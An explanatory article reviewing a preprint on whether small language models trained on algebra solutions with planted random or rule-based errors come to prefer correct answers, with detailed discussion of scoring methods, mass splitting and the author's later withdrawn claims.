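# Whether language models learn truth or consistency from mixed-quality training data

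## The question, the training texts and the models

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it on a corpus, a large collection of documents, by adjusting it to give those documents as high a probability as possible. The procedure doesn't label answers as right or wrong, so a page with a wrong answer changes the model in the same way as a page with a right one. Yet trained models tend to answer many questions correctly even when their training documents contradict each other on the answer, and the procedure doesn't make it obvious why.

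Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, briefly reviews several explanations from earlier work. Larger models do better on factual questions, and models get a fact right more often when the corpus states it more often. Researchers have also found patterns of internal activity that correlate with whether a statement is true. These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary text, because the correct answer is usually also the more common one and tends to appear in more carefully written documents.

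A test without those advantages would train a model from scratch only on text in which correct and incorrect answers appear equally often, in the same format, and to the same kinds of problem. If the model still favoured the correct answers, correctness itself might have little to do with it, since correct answers share other properties, such as all following from one set of rules. Krestnikov's preprint, the most direct evidence on this so far, reports experiments on small models trained on mathematical texts with planted errors. The hypothesis is that training favours whichever body of answers takes fewer bits to describe, so it favours correct answers only over errors that have no pattern of their own.

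### Prediction, loss and code length

Text reaches a model in units called tokens. In most of these experiments a token is a single character. Suppose a model has read a worked algebra solution as far as "2x + 1", and the next character in the document is "5". Training charges the model according to the probability it had given to that "5":

- probability 1/2: −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit
- probability 1/8: −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits

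The logarithm of the probability is the log-probability, and its negative is the loss on that token. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, the single number that training pushes down. Logarithms make the bookkeeping simple, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its characters, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. An answer of two characters with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 has probability 1/8, a total loss of 3 bits and an average of 1.5 bits per character. (Machine-learning software mostly uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

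The word "bit" is literal here, because a method called arithmetic coding can turn any predictive model into a file compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next character, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice for the character that actually comes next, divides that slice in the same way, and repeats this to the end of the text. The lower the probability the model gave a character, the more the interval shrinks. The coder then writes a binary fraction that lies inside the final interval. A narrower interval takes more digits, and the number of digits equals the summed loss to within two bits for the entire text. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly.

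Lowering the loss is therefore the same task as shortening the compressed file. Information theorists have long known this, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) studies large language models as compressors for that reason. But decompressing the file also requires the model, and the file's length doesn't include the bits needed to describe the model. The hypothesis about shorter descriptions depends on those extra bits.

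Suppose the corpus contains two contradictory documents. They are identical through "2x + 1", then one continues with the correct "5" and the other with an incorrect "1". A model that gives each continuation a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on each document. A model that gives the correct "5" a probability of 0.9 and the "1" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 0.15 bits on the correct document and 3.32 bits on the incorrect one. Favouring the correct answer therefore raises the average loss from 1 bit to 1.74 bits.

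The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, whatever those are, so a model that perfectly predicted a half-wrong corpus would be wrong half the time.

Any preference for correct answers must arise in one of two other ways. First, the incorrect documents may not all continue with the same character, as the example assumed. If wrong continuations are spread over ten different values, each has a small probability, and the correct one is more likely than any of them even though it has no more than half of the total probability. Whether this counts as a preference depends on the scoring method, so the choice of method matters a good deal. Second, a model is also given problems that were not in its training data. It has no frequencies to reproduce for these and can only extend patterns it learned elsewhere. A rule of algebra extends to a new problem,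 but a set of unrelated errors does not, or at least not to any particular wrong answer.

### What counts as true

"Truth" has a narrow meaning here. In the mathematical texts, it means that the steps of a derivation are correct. In a companion experiment on Wikipedia paragraphs, it means that a paragraph has its original people, places and numbers rather than substitutes. Krestnikov cautions that "models compress text, not reality". A model "prefers" an answer if it gives that answer a higher probability than some alternative, which implies nothing about what the model believes.

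Mathematics suits the purpose because a program can check every answer, and the experimenter can produce errors of any kind in any quantity. The drawback is that school algebra differs from most of what people write about, including history and medicine. It has a far sharper line between right and wrong, and its correct answers all come from a few short rules.

### How the training texts are made

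A program writes problems of four types: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each comes with a solution in numbered steps and a final answer, in plain English with mathematical notation. SymPy, an open-source Python library for symbolic mathematics, verifies the solutions, and no human labels anything. The program then makes incorrect versions of the solutions, and the experiments vary how it makes them.

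Krestnikov illustrates this with the task of expanding and simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the bracket and then collects the terms in x. The table compares this solution with two kinds of error, and the last row applies the paper's false rule to this problem.

| Version | After expanding the bracket | After subtracting 4x |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6x + 15 | 2x + 15 |
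| Random error | 6x + 15 | 2x + 11 |
| Coherent error | 6x + 5 | 2x + 5 |

A random error is a plausible slip that the generator draws separately for each problem. Here the bracket is correct, but the subtraction gives 11 instead of 15. A reader could not have predicted the 11 from the problem, and it could just as easily have been 13 or 18.

A coherent error comes from a false rule that the generator applies to every problem of a type. In this case the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which leaves the second term unmultiplied. It turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, and the remaining steps are correct algebra applied to that wrong result. Under the same rule, 4(3x + 2) − 5x becomes 7x + 2 instead of 7x + 8. A reader who knows the rule can predict the wrong answer to any such problem as surely as the right one. The other problem types have their own false rules. One of the rules for derivatives drops terms,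 and an earlier version of the paper describes a multiplication rule, a × b = a(b − 1), which makes 6 × 7 equal 36.

Someone who knows algebra sees at once that ab + c is a mistake. Substituting a number would also show this, since with x = 1 the original expression equals 17 and 2x + 5 equals 7. But a model can use such a check only if the corpus contains it, and the basic training texts leave checks out. In those texts, the true rule and the false one are both regular ways of getting from problems to answers, and the false one is slightly shorter.

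The two kinds of error also differ in how many steps they corrupt. A standard random error corrupts exactly one step of a solution, while a false rule corrupts every step where it applies, about three per problem on average. A difference in outcome might therefore reflect the number of corrupted steps rather than the regularity of the errors. To control for this, Krestnikov also generated "matched random" errors, which corrupt as many steps as the coherent errors do, but at random positions and with random values.

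False rules can also contradict one another. For example, one rule might make every sum too large by one, and another might make it too small by one. Each rule is simple, but no single function reproduces both, and a model that has learned both rules still cannot predict which one will be applied to a given problem. The selector is the procedure that chooses the rule for each problem. In the basic version of the design, it chooses at random from a set of two to ten rules. The resulting errors fall between the random and coherent kinds, because each error follows a rule but the rule is chosen at random.

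A correct and an incorrect solution can look almost identical. In the paper's format, the example takes about 125 characters, including the problem statement. If the random error carries through to the answer line, the incorrect text differs from the correct one in two characters, with a 1 in place of a 5 in the last step and again in the answer. A trained model can easily predict the second 1 by copying the first, so nearly all of the difference in how hard the two texts are to predict comes from one character. The rest of the solution, including its wording and layout, is the same in both, which keeps format out of the comparison.

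### The standard and the denoising corpus

The same correct and incorrect solutions can go into a corpus in two arrangements.

In the standard corpus, each problem appears once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution. Usually half the solutions are correct, but other versions lower that share to as little as 10 per cent. Because each problem has only one solution, the only conflict is between problems, some of which follow the distributive law while others break it. A model large enough to memorise every problem with its solution would encounter no conflict in its training text.

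In the denoising corpora, each problem appears with its correct solution and also with one or more incorrect ones, much as people who ask the same question in many places get conflicting replies. Even a model that memorised such a corpus could not predict which solution follows a given problem, and where the solutions diverge it would get the lowest loss by splitting the probability between them. Each corpus contains 5,000 different problems. In two of them, every problem has one correct solution and one incorrect one, with a random error in one corpus and a coherent error in the other. Two noisier corpora pair every correct solution with two or four incorrect ones, each with a different random error, for totals of 15,000 and 25,000 solutions. An earlier version of the paper also included, as an exploratory baseline, a corpus with two random errors per problem and no correct solution. This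 baseline helps test whether correct derivations have some surface property, such as smaller numbers, that makes them easy to predict even for a model that has never seen one.

The denoising corpus makes it easier to measure whether a model prefers correct solutions. When a problem appears exactly once with its correct solution and once with an incorrect one, a model that only reproduces its training text should give the two equal probability, and any preference can be measured against that baseline. The standard corpus has no such baseline for individual problems, because it includes only one of the two answers to each.

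In the retitled version, Krestnikov ran the denoising experiments in PyTorch on rented graphics processors and the standard ones in MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, on a Mac. Nothing suggests that this altered the results much, but a difference of a few points between a standard and a denoising figure could come partly from the software or hardware. Comparisons of random and coherent errors within one arrangement do not have this problem, because both were tested under the same conditions.

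### The models

The main experiments use four sizes of transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. All four follow the general design of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, in which each position in the text can use information only from earlier positions.

| Name in the paper | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 | 256 | 4 | about 3.5 million |
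| Small | 6 | 384 | 6 | about 12 million |
| Medium | 8 | 512 | 8 | about 26 million |
| Large | 12 | 768 | 12 | about 86 million |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Layers are successive rounds of processing, the width is how many numbers represent each character inside the network, and attention heads are the parts that look up earlier positions. The size names are relative to this series, and even its "large" model has fewer parameters than the smallest GPT-2, which had 117 million. Krestnikov puts production models at 7 billion to more than 400 billion parameters.

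Every model starts from random parameters and is trained only on the experimental corpus. This matters more than the models' small size, because pretraining would have included a great deal of correct algebra, which could leave a model with a preference for right answers. Here, any such preference has to come from the corpus or from a built-in bias in the network and training method towards certain patterns.

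A training run takes 5,000 steps. At each step the model processes 32 sequences of 256 characters, and AdamW, a standard algorithm, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The alphabet has about 57 characters. In the learning curves, accuracy on the test problems levels off by step 3,000 or 4,000 at all four sizes, so too little training probably doesn't explain the differences between sizes.

The model reads about 41 million characters in total per run. A denoising corpus with two solutions per problem holds 10,000 solutions, or about 1.25 million characters if the printed example is typical in length, so the model would read the whole corpus more than thirty times. The largest of the four models has nearly 70 parameters for every character in the corpus. It could easily memorise the text, so it matters whether a score was measured on problems from the corpus or on new ones. For the comparison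 of correct and incorrect answers, Krestnikov generated test problems from a separate random seed. A later series of runs splits the problems by a hash of their parameters, a fixed computation that always assigns the same problem to the same set, so no problem can appear in both training and test. For the denoising corpora, the latest version also reports measurements on the training problems, because the baseline of equal probability is exact there.

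Using single characters as tokens could affect the outcome. Commercial models process text in larger chunks, often words or parts of words, so a number such as 15 may be one token. Krestnikov repeated the main conditions at the smallest size using a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 1,000 such chunks, and the contrast between random and coherent errors remained.

Most of the central conditions ran with four seeds, or four training runs that differ only in their random starting points. Some ran with two, including the 86-million-parameter models on the denoising corpora in the retitled version. The ± figures in the latest version are population standard deviations across seeds, which are about 13 per cent lower than the more usual sample standard deviation with four runs and about 29 per cent lower with two. Spread is also hard to judge from only two runs. Differences of two or three points between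 neighbouring model sizes are therefore often unreliable, though large gaps between conditions can still be meaningful.

To test whether the results depend on the GPT-2 architecture, Krestnikov also trained models with the architecture of Qwen3, a more recent model family from Alibaba. Qwen3 handles word order, attention and the arithmetic within each layer differently. The first of these models had 28 layers and 420 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers, and trained on the same denoising texts as the smaller models. Further runs used Qwen3-style models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, nearly 900 times the size of the tiny model, again trained only on synthetic mathematics.

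Another model of this kind was trained mostly on educational web pages, with contradictory mathematics making up 8 per cent of its corpus. The retitled version lists it at about 1 billion parameters, with one seed per condition. The latest version lists its web-text experiment at 490 million parameters, with two seeds, and marks the values as descriptive. The evidence at the scale of billions of parameters therefore comes from models trained only on mathematics, and the phrase "1B scale on a mixed natural-text corpus" in the retitled abstract is best disregarded.

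### The preprint and its versions

Krestnikov posted the first version in March 2026 under the title *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*. A retitled version kept the central claim, that models trained on contradictory text follow consistency and reach the truth only where errors are irregular, and reported it for models of up to about 1 billion parameters. The latest version adds 81 logged runs from a set of controls carried out in August 2026. These include runs with the billion-scale models, runs with error assignments that a model could in principle learn, and repeats of earlier conditions. Krestnikov found that the usual score was biased in favour of correct answers and, under the heading "What we withdraw", lists the claims that no longer hold. Krestnikov may therefore no longer interpret a percentage from the versions before August in the same way, even if it is quoted accurately.

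Krestnikov is the sole author of all this work and has also made the strongest criticism so far of its early results. The preprint ends with the checklist that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires of submissions, but authors fill it in themselves. Krestnikov names no journal or conference that has accepted the paper and no other group that has repeated the experiments. Repeating them would be fairly easy, because the code, the generators and the outputs of individual runs are public and the experiments need little computing time. The original ones took an estimated 150 hours on graphics processors and about 100 on a desktop Mac, and the August programme took roughly 45 hours on a single H100, a data-centre processor from Nvidia.

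## How a preference for correct answers is measured

A language model produces probabilities, and an experimenter needs a rule for turning them into a statement such as "this model prefers correct answers". Krestnikov has used five such rules across the versions of the preprint. A score from any of them means little unless we know what a model with no preference would score. This baseline, called the frequency-matching null, is the score of a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text. Even when half the corpus is correct, the null is not 50 per cent under every rule, and this bias led Krestnikov to withdraw several earlier claims.

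### Loss over whole files

The crudest score is the model's average loss per token on a file of incorrect solutions minus its average loss per token on a file of correct ones. A positive score means that the model predicts the correct file better. For a half-correct standard corpus with random errors, the first version of the preprint reports a score of +0.0115. The score is tiny partly because the averages include all the characters that correct and incorrect solutions share.

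The bigger problem is that the two files differ in more than correctness. In a standard corpus they contain different problems, and incorrect solutions may also be longer or more repetitive. One early experiment added remarks that explained away the failures of the incorrect solutions. The whole-file difference changed with the type of remark, but when Krestnikov compared correct and incorrect answers to the same problems, the models chose the correct one about 49 per cent of the time in every condition, so the change had come from the statistics of the added text. The whole-file difference also depends on the proportion of correct solutions in the corpus, and its sign flips when only 10 per cent are correct. A model with no preference for correct answers would be expected to show a difference of zero only if the two files were alike in everything except correctness, which they rarely are.

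### Pair accuracy

Comparing two answers to the same problem removes most of these differences. The test program gives the model a problem and measures its loss on the correct completion and on one incorrect completion, excluding the problem's tokens. Pair accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct completion has the lower average loss per token. It was the main score until the latest version, and the 85 per cent in the retitled abstract is a pair accuracy.

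Pairwise accuracy measures how often a model favours the correct completion, but not by how much. A model that favours the correct completion by 51 to 49 on every problem scores 100 per cent, the same as a model that favours it by 99 to 1. The average margin can even favour the incorrect completions when the model favours the correct one in most pairs. In the exploratory baseline without correct solutions, the model favoured the correct completion in 54 to 60 per cent of pairs, but the average loss was lower on the incorrect completions because the model heavily favoured the error in a minority of pairs.

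The test sets are also large, with 4,951 pairs in the first version, so almost any departure from 50 per cent is statistically significant. That helps only if 50 per cent is the right baseline, which it is, at least approximately, for coherent errors but not for random ones. Coherent errors follow one false rule, which gives one false answer per problem. A frequency-matching model therefore gives the correct and false completions a probability of 0.5 each, and small accidents of training determine which comes out ahead.

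### How mass splitting favours the correct answer

The correct answer to the algebra problem from earlier is 2x + 15. Suppose the error generator could have replaced the 15 with 11, 13, 14 or 18. The corpus contains only one of these errors, say 11, but nothing in the problem predicts which. Unless the model has memorised this problem, it does best to divide the half of its probability that goes to false answers among all four errors.

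| Completion | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 15 (correct) | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 2x + 11 | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| 2x + 13 | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| 2x + 14 | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| 2x + 18 | 0.125 | 3 bits |

This model has no preference for correct answers, since it gives correct and incorrect answers half of the probability each, just as the corpus does. But the incorrect half is split among several false completions, an effect called mass splitting. The correct completion is therefore four times as likely as each false one, and the model's pair accuracy is 100 per cent.

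Two false strings are enough for the correct completion to win every comparison when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This is sufficient to explain a jump in pair accuracy when a second false rule enters the corpus. The correct completion can win every pair even when wrong answers have 79 per cent of the probability, as happens if it has a probability of 0.21 and each of four false completions has 0.1975. With n equally likely false strings, the correct one wins if it has more than 1/(n + 1) of the total probability.

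*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had already described the same effect in multiple-choice tests, where it works against the correct answer. A model may divide its probability between "computer" and "PC" when only one of them is a listed option. The listed string then looks less likely than the idea it expresses, and a wrong option can score higher. In Krestnikov's experiments, the probability is split among false answers instead, which favors the correct one.

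A later paper on the same problem, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), states that splitting cannot change the model's choice when the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two most probable listed answers. In the algebra example, a pairwise test lists 15 and 11, whose probabilities differ by 0.375. The unlisted errors, 13, 14 and 18, also add up to 0.375, so the condition fails, and adding their probability to that of 11 gives an exact tie with 15.

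Whether to add the probabilities of different incorrect answers depends partly on the question being asked. "Computer" and "PC" can be added because they mean the same thing, whereas 11 and 13 contradict each other as much as either contradicts 15. Pair accuracy is a fair way to show which single answer the model rates highest, and that is the correct one. Testing whether the model favours correct answers over incorrect ones requires adding the probabilities of the incorrect answers. The hypothesis about description length also requires the sum, because it concerns whole sets of answers.

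### Realized share and family share

Both of the remaining probability scores take into account how far apart the completions' probabilities are, as well as which is higher. The realized share is the probability of the correct completion divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the one false completion in the corpus. In the example, which again assumes a model with no preference, the realized share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80 per cent.

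The null of the realized share depends on what the model has learned about the errors. If it has memorised that this problem comes with an 11, it gives 11 the full 0.5 probability of a false answer, and the realized share is 50 per cent. If it has not learned which of n equally likely errors to expect, each gets 0.5/n and the realized share is n/(n + 1). The number of possible errors differs between problems, so the null for a whole test set is the average of these fractions. A realized share of 70 per cent could therefore mean that the model prefers correct answers, or only that it has not learned which error the selector chose. The realized share is thus a poor measure of preference, though it can help to show whether a model has learned the selector.

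The family share puts every false completion that the generator can produce into the sum:

family share = P(c | x) / [P(c | x) + P(f₁ | x) + P(f₂ | x) + … + P(fₙ | x)]

Here x is the problem, c is the correct completion, and f₁ to fₙ are the distinct false ones. The program runs each string through the model and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, without generating any text. In the example, the family share is 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125), which is 0.5. The fraction excludes strings outside the list, such as garbled answers, so a family share of 60 per cent doesn't mean that the model would answer correctly 60 per cent of the time.

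On the denoising corpus with one error per problem, the null is exactly 50 per cent. A frequency-matching model gives the correct completion a probability of 0.5 and the false family the other 0.5, whether it puts all of the false family's share on a memorised 11, spreads it evenly over four strings or does something in between. With K incorrect solutions per problem, the null is 1/(K + 1), which is 33.3 per cent for two and 20 per cent for four. For a new problem, the 50 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the model carries over the general mix of the corpus.

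The calculation also assumes that no two problems share a string, and the main figures come from a set of problems filtered for this. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model has a family share of 59.0 per cent and a pair accuracy of 87.4 per cent on that set. On a wider, unfiltered set, its family share is 56.3 per cent, though that figure comes from only two runs.

Krestnikov estimates that pair accuracy overstates the excess above chance by a factor of three to four. But no fixed correction can convert old percentages into new ones. On the denoising corpus with random errors, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 53.1 percentage points in the tiny model to 52.5, 45.1 and 28.4 points as the models get larger. If only pair accuracy is available, a trend across model sizes may come from this shrinking gap rather than from a change in preference.

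### Where the family share goes wrong

The family share removes the effect of splitting but has several weaknesses, the most serious of which is leakage. A small model can't predict sharply, so it gives some probability to strings that never occurred in its training text, including false completions. To measure this, Krestnikov scored models that had trained on no false rule at all and so should get 100 per cent. The 86-million-parameter model gets 99.7, but the 3.5-million-parameter model gets only 64.1, which means that more than a third of the probability counted goes to errors that were not in its training text.

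So a tiny model with a family share of 45 per cent after training on a half-wrong corpus may not favour errors. Subtracting the leak isn't a reliable fix, because a model trained on errors may not leak as much as one trained without them. The leak also depends on the architecture, which complicates comparisons between the GPT-2-style and Qwen3-style models. The problem is close to negligible for the GPT-2 design at 86 million parameters, which is one reason to give results at that size more weight than those from smaller models.

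Lack of skill lowers the score even further. Suppose a model has learned what an answer looks like but can't do the algebra. If it gives equal probability to the correct completion and eight false ones, its family share is 1/9, or 11 per cent. In one of the test sets, problems have an average of 8.2 false completions. The low score comes from the number of false completions, not from a preference for them. As the model learns algebra, its score will rise towards 50 per cent without any preference for truth. Leakage and lack of skill both push the score down, so a family share clearly above the null is much stronger evidence of a preference for truth than a share below it is of a preference for falsehood.

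String length can move the score in either direction because each additional token can only lower a string's probability. A predictable extra character barely lowers it, but an extra digit that the model can predict no better than chance divides it by ten. The false rules tend to shorten answers, and on the denoising corpus the coherent errors are on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct completions. This gives false answers a small advantage unrelated to truth or consistency.

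For this reason Krestnikov also reports the family share on a length-matched subset, in which the correct and false completions have the same number of tokens. In a series of runs on the large model with random errors, matching raised the share by one point when each problem had one error and lowered it by nearly five when each had four. Matching also left only 1,179 of 4,565 problems, and these may not be typical because they are the ones in which a mistake doesn't change the length of the completion.

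Pair accuracy uses the average loss per token, so if two completions have the same total probability, the longer one has the lower average loss and wins. This seems to matter little in practice. In the retitled version, length matching changed pair accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. Splitting biases the score far more.

Finally, the method requires a list of the false completions. This is easy for synthetic algebra, because the program that made the errors can also list every other error it could have made. It is much harder for ordinary text. When Krestnikov tried the method on Wikipedia paragraphs with one replaced name, the list averaged 2,764 false strings per paragraph, and even models trained on unaltered paragraphs scored below 6 per cent instead of close to 100. The scores were low because the small probabilities of the false strings added up. If the right name has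 a probability of 5 per cent and each of 2,764 wrong ones has 0.03 per cent, the wrong ones together have about 83 per cent. A family share measured under those conditions does not show whether a model prefers correct answers.

### Checking what the model writes

A more direct approach is to give the model problems and check its answers. Krestnikov tested each model on 500 problems, using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at each step, and checked the results with SymPy. This approach needs no list of false completions, and it measures something a user would see.

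Accuracy on generated answers also measures skill. The large models trained with random errors solved none of the multi-step arithmetic problems, although they distinguished correct from incorrect solutions well in paired tests on the same kind of problem. One wrong digit early in a long calculation spoils what follows, so a score of zero doesn't show which answers the model would favour.

Splitting affects greedy decoding for the same reason that it affects pair accuracy. In the algebra example, after the model has written "2x + 1", the correct next character, 5, has a probability of 0.5 and each alternative has 0.125. Greedy decoding therefore writes the correct answer every time, even though half of the probability is on errors. If the errors followed one coherent false rule, two characters would tie. A model trained on random errors could therefore have much higher greedy accuracy than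 one trained on a coherent false rule, even if both merely reproduced their training frequencies.

Pair accuracy and greedy generation share a bias, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the preference wasn't an artefact of the evaluation, although the retitled version cited it as evidence. Sampling, in which the program draws each character at random according to the model's probabilities, would avoid this problem. The model in the example would then answer correctly half of the time, the same rate as in its training text.

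The size of the bias depends on where the answers diverge, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If the correct number were 9 and the possible errors were still 11, 13, 14 and 18, all four errors would begin with 1, so their probabilities would add up at the first character and 1 would tie with 9. The correct answer would then lose the advantage it has when whole strings are compared. This can happen often with character tokens, which makes the exact null of greedy generation hard to calculate.

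If a user always takes the model's most probable answer, that answer can be correct even when the training text contains many scattered errors. A correct answer with half the probability still ranks first when many different wrong answers split the other half. This could explain part of why models answer well after training on contradictory text. But it requires only that the errors differ from one another, not that the model favour correct answers over incorrect ones as a group.

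| Score | Frequency-matching null | Known biases |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in loss over whole files | Zero only if the files differ in nothing but correctness | Different problems, lengths and wording; the mix of the corpus |
| Pair accuracy | About 50% with one possible false completion; up to 100% with several | Mass splitting; ignores the size of the margin |
| Realized share | 50% if the model has learned which error goes with the problem; the average of n/(n + 1) if it has not | Mass splitting; depends on memorisation |
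| Family share | Exactly 50% on a denoising corpus with one error per problem; 1/(K + 1) with K errors | Leakage and lack of skill lower it; favours shorter strings; needs a full list of false completions |
| Greedy generation checked by SymPy | About 50% with one possible false completion; up to 100% with several, if the model can do the problems | Mass splitting; lack of skill; depends on where the answers diverge |

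## Random errors against one consistent false rule

The main experiment compares the two denoising corpora that have one incorrect solution per problem. The errors are random in one corpus and coherent in the other, meaning that they all come from one false rule. If training favours answers that take fewer bits to describe, correct completions should get more than half of the probability when the errors are random and about half when they are coherent. Krestnikov trained four models of each size on each corpus. The scores below come from problems in the training text, where the family share under the null hypothesis is exactly 50 per cent.

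| Parameters | Random errors: family share | Random errors: realized share | Random errors: pair accuracy | Coherent errors: family share | Coherent errors: family share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

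With random errors, only the 86-million-parameter model has a family share above 50 per cent. Its share is 59.0 per cent, which means that the correct completion has about 1.4 times the combined probability of all the listed errors (12 per problem on average). The result is stable across the four runs, and the lowest of their 95 per cent confidence intervals is 57.2 to 59.0 per cent. The model's realized share (77.6 per cent) and pair accuracy (87.4 per cent) are much higher, mostly because of mass splitting.

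A preference of this size raises the training loss very little. If the model split its probability 59 to 41 between correct and incorrect answers on every problem, its average loss for that choice would be 1.024 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Training therefore does little to remove a mild preference, and a small difference in how easily the model learns the two kinds of answer could be enough to sustain one.

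The three smaller models have family shares below 50 per cent, but this doesn't mean they favour errors, because lack of skill and leakage both lower the score. Leakage probably isn't the whole explanation at 12 and 26 million parameters, because models of those sizes trained on no false rule scored 93.2 and 97.3 per cent on a different set of arithmetic problems. The rise from 18.6 to 59.0 per cent therefore combines growing skill with any preference, and the two are hard to separate.

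With coherent errors, no model prefers the correct answer. The family share is between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, and about half of the shortfall from 50 disappears when the completions are the same length. Krestnikov attributed the low scores to the simplicity of the false rules in an earlier draft, but now considers that explanation wrong and draws no conclusion from the shortfall. Each problem has only one false completion in this condition, so mass splitting can't affect the result.

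At 86 million parameters, the two conditions still differ by about ten percentage points in family share, compared with nearly forty in pair accuracy.

### The standard corpus

In the standard corpus, each problem appears with only one solution, so any preference must come from what the model learned on other problems. With random errors, the family share rises from 50.2 per cent in the smallest model to 59.4 per cent in the largest, but with coherent errors it stays between 47.3 and 50.1 per cent.

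The two designs agree closely at 86 million parameters, where random errors give 59.4 per cent in one and 59.0 in the other. The standard corpus uses a different error generator, with an average of 5.5 possible false completions per problem instead of 12, so the result at that size doesn't depend on one particular list of errors.

The two designs give different results for smaller models. At 3.5 million parameters, the family share is 50.2 per cent on the standard corpus and 18.6 per cent on the denoising corpus. The shorter list of errors probably explains part of the difference, because a weak model has fewer false strings to spread its probability over. The denoising corpus may also be harder to learn from. In the retitled version, pair accuracy with random errors was lower on the denoising corpus at every size, though the gap narrowed from 14 points in the smallest model to 3 in the largest.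 Krestnikov suggested at the time that models handle contradictions within a problem less well than contradictions between problems.

It is therefore unclear whether a model of 12 or 26 million parameters prefers correct answers to random errors. Results on the standard corpus suggest a small preference that grows with model size, while results on the denoising corpus show none. The family share on the standard corpus could also rise because larger models have less leakage, even if the preference stayed the same.

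Coherent errors produce about the same result in both designs, but the standard corpus is the more informative test. A model could score 50 per cent on the denoising corpus by memorising both solutions to each problem. To score 50 per cent on new problems, it has to apply the true rule and the false one about equally often. A family share close to 50 per cent on the standard corpus therefore suggests that the model has learned both rules and favours neither.

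### What remains of the first version's contrast

The first version of the preprint based its central claim on pair accuracy in the standard corpus. In the smallest model, pair accuracy was 83.1 per cent with random errors and 47.2 per cent with coherent ones, a gap of 36 points. The retitled version gives 79.5 per cent for the same random-error condition. Measured by family share, the results in the latest version are 50.2 per cent with random errors and 47.3 per cent with coherent ones, a gap of only three points.

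The first version also reported that the preference for correct answers over random errors grew with model size, from 83.1 per cent in the smallest model to 89.1 in the largest. Family share on the standard corpus also rises with size, but the smallest model shows no preference. The first version suggested that even a tiny model strongly favours correct answers, and the revised measurements don't support that.

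The claim about coherent errors has held up much better. In the retitled version, pair accuracy for the four sizes was 47.2, 49.6, 52.6 and 51.4 per cent, and the family shares show the same pattern. A model trained on equal amounts of true algebra and one of these false algebras does not clearly favour the true one. The finding may not apply to every rule, because the latest version reports one false rule of a different construction that receives less probability than the correct answer.

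Two control experiments were meant to show which property of the errors mattered. In the first, the false rules contradicted one another, and pair accuracy was 49.0 per cent. This result fits poorly with the paper's title at the time, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*. If consistency among the rules were what protected false answers, contradictory rules should have lost to the correct ones.

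One possible explanation is that the rules conflicted across problems but still gave each problem a single predictable wrong answer. Pair accuracy is consistent with this, since it rose to 77.6 per cent in another series from the first version, where a random draw chose between two false rules for each problem. The file compressor gzip also shrank the contradictory solutions to almost exactly the same fraction of their original size as the correct ones. On this reading, a model can learn false rules as easily as true ones even if the false rules make no mathematical sense together, provided that each problem has one predictable wrong answer.

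The second control used the matched random errors, which corrupt as many steps as the coherent ones. Pair accuracy was 74.5 per cent, far above the result for coherent errors at any size. Corrupting more steps therefore doesn't by itself reduce pair accuracy to chance.

But the control doesn't rule out mass splitting, and it may make the problem worse. If three steps are wrong and each could take any of four wrong values, there are 64 possible combinations before counting the different positions. A model that reproduced training frequencies would divide the false half of its probability among all of them, so the correct completion would be much more probable than the false one in each comparison. A model with no preference, or a modest one, might therefore score 74.5 per cent.

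### What the models write

Krestnikov also checked the answers the models generated. Models trained with random errors solved between 31.1 and 52.8 per cent of the 500 test problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved between 20.8 and 35.5 per cent. None of them generated a correct answer to a multi-step arithmetic problem, so all the successes came from factoring, equations and derivatives.

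Users get more wrong answers when the incorrect training text follows one false rule than when the same amount contains random errors. But a model can show this difference without preferring truth, because greedy decoding has the same bias as pair accuracy.

Suppose two models, one trained with random errors and the other with coherent errors, are equally good at algebra and only reproduce the frequencies in their training text. For the model trained with coherent errors, two answers would be equally frequent, so it would solve about half as many problems as the other. If the model trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent, the one trained with coherent errors should solve about 26 per cent.

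The best result with coherent errors was 35.5 per cent, so the observed difference is smaller than this calculation predicts. One possible reason is that random errors can share a first digit and tie with the correct answer there, which would lower the results for random errors. Small differences in learning could also break ties in favour of the true rule more often than not. The generation results are compatible with a mild preference for correct answers over random errors, but add little evidence for one.

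### Training problems and new problems

The model scored 59.0 per cent on problems it had already read with both solutions. That score could reflect memory as well as algebra, and memory would probably help the model less on new questions.

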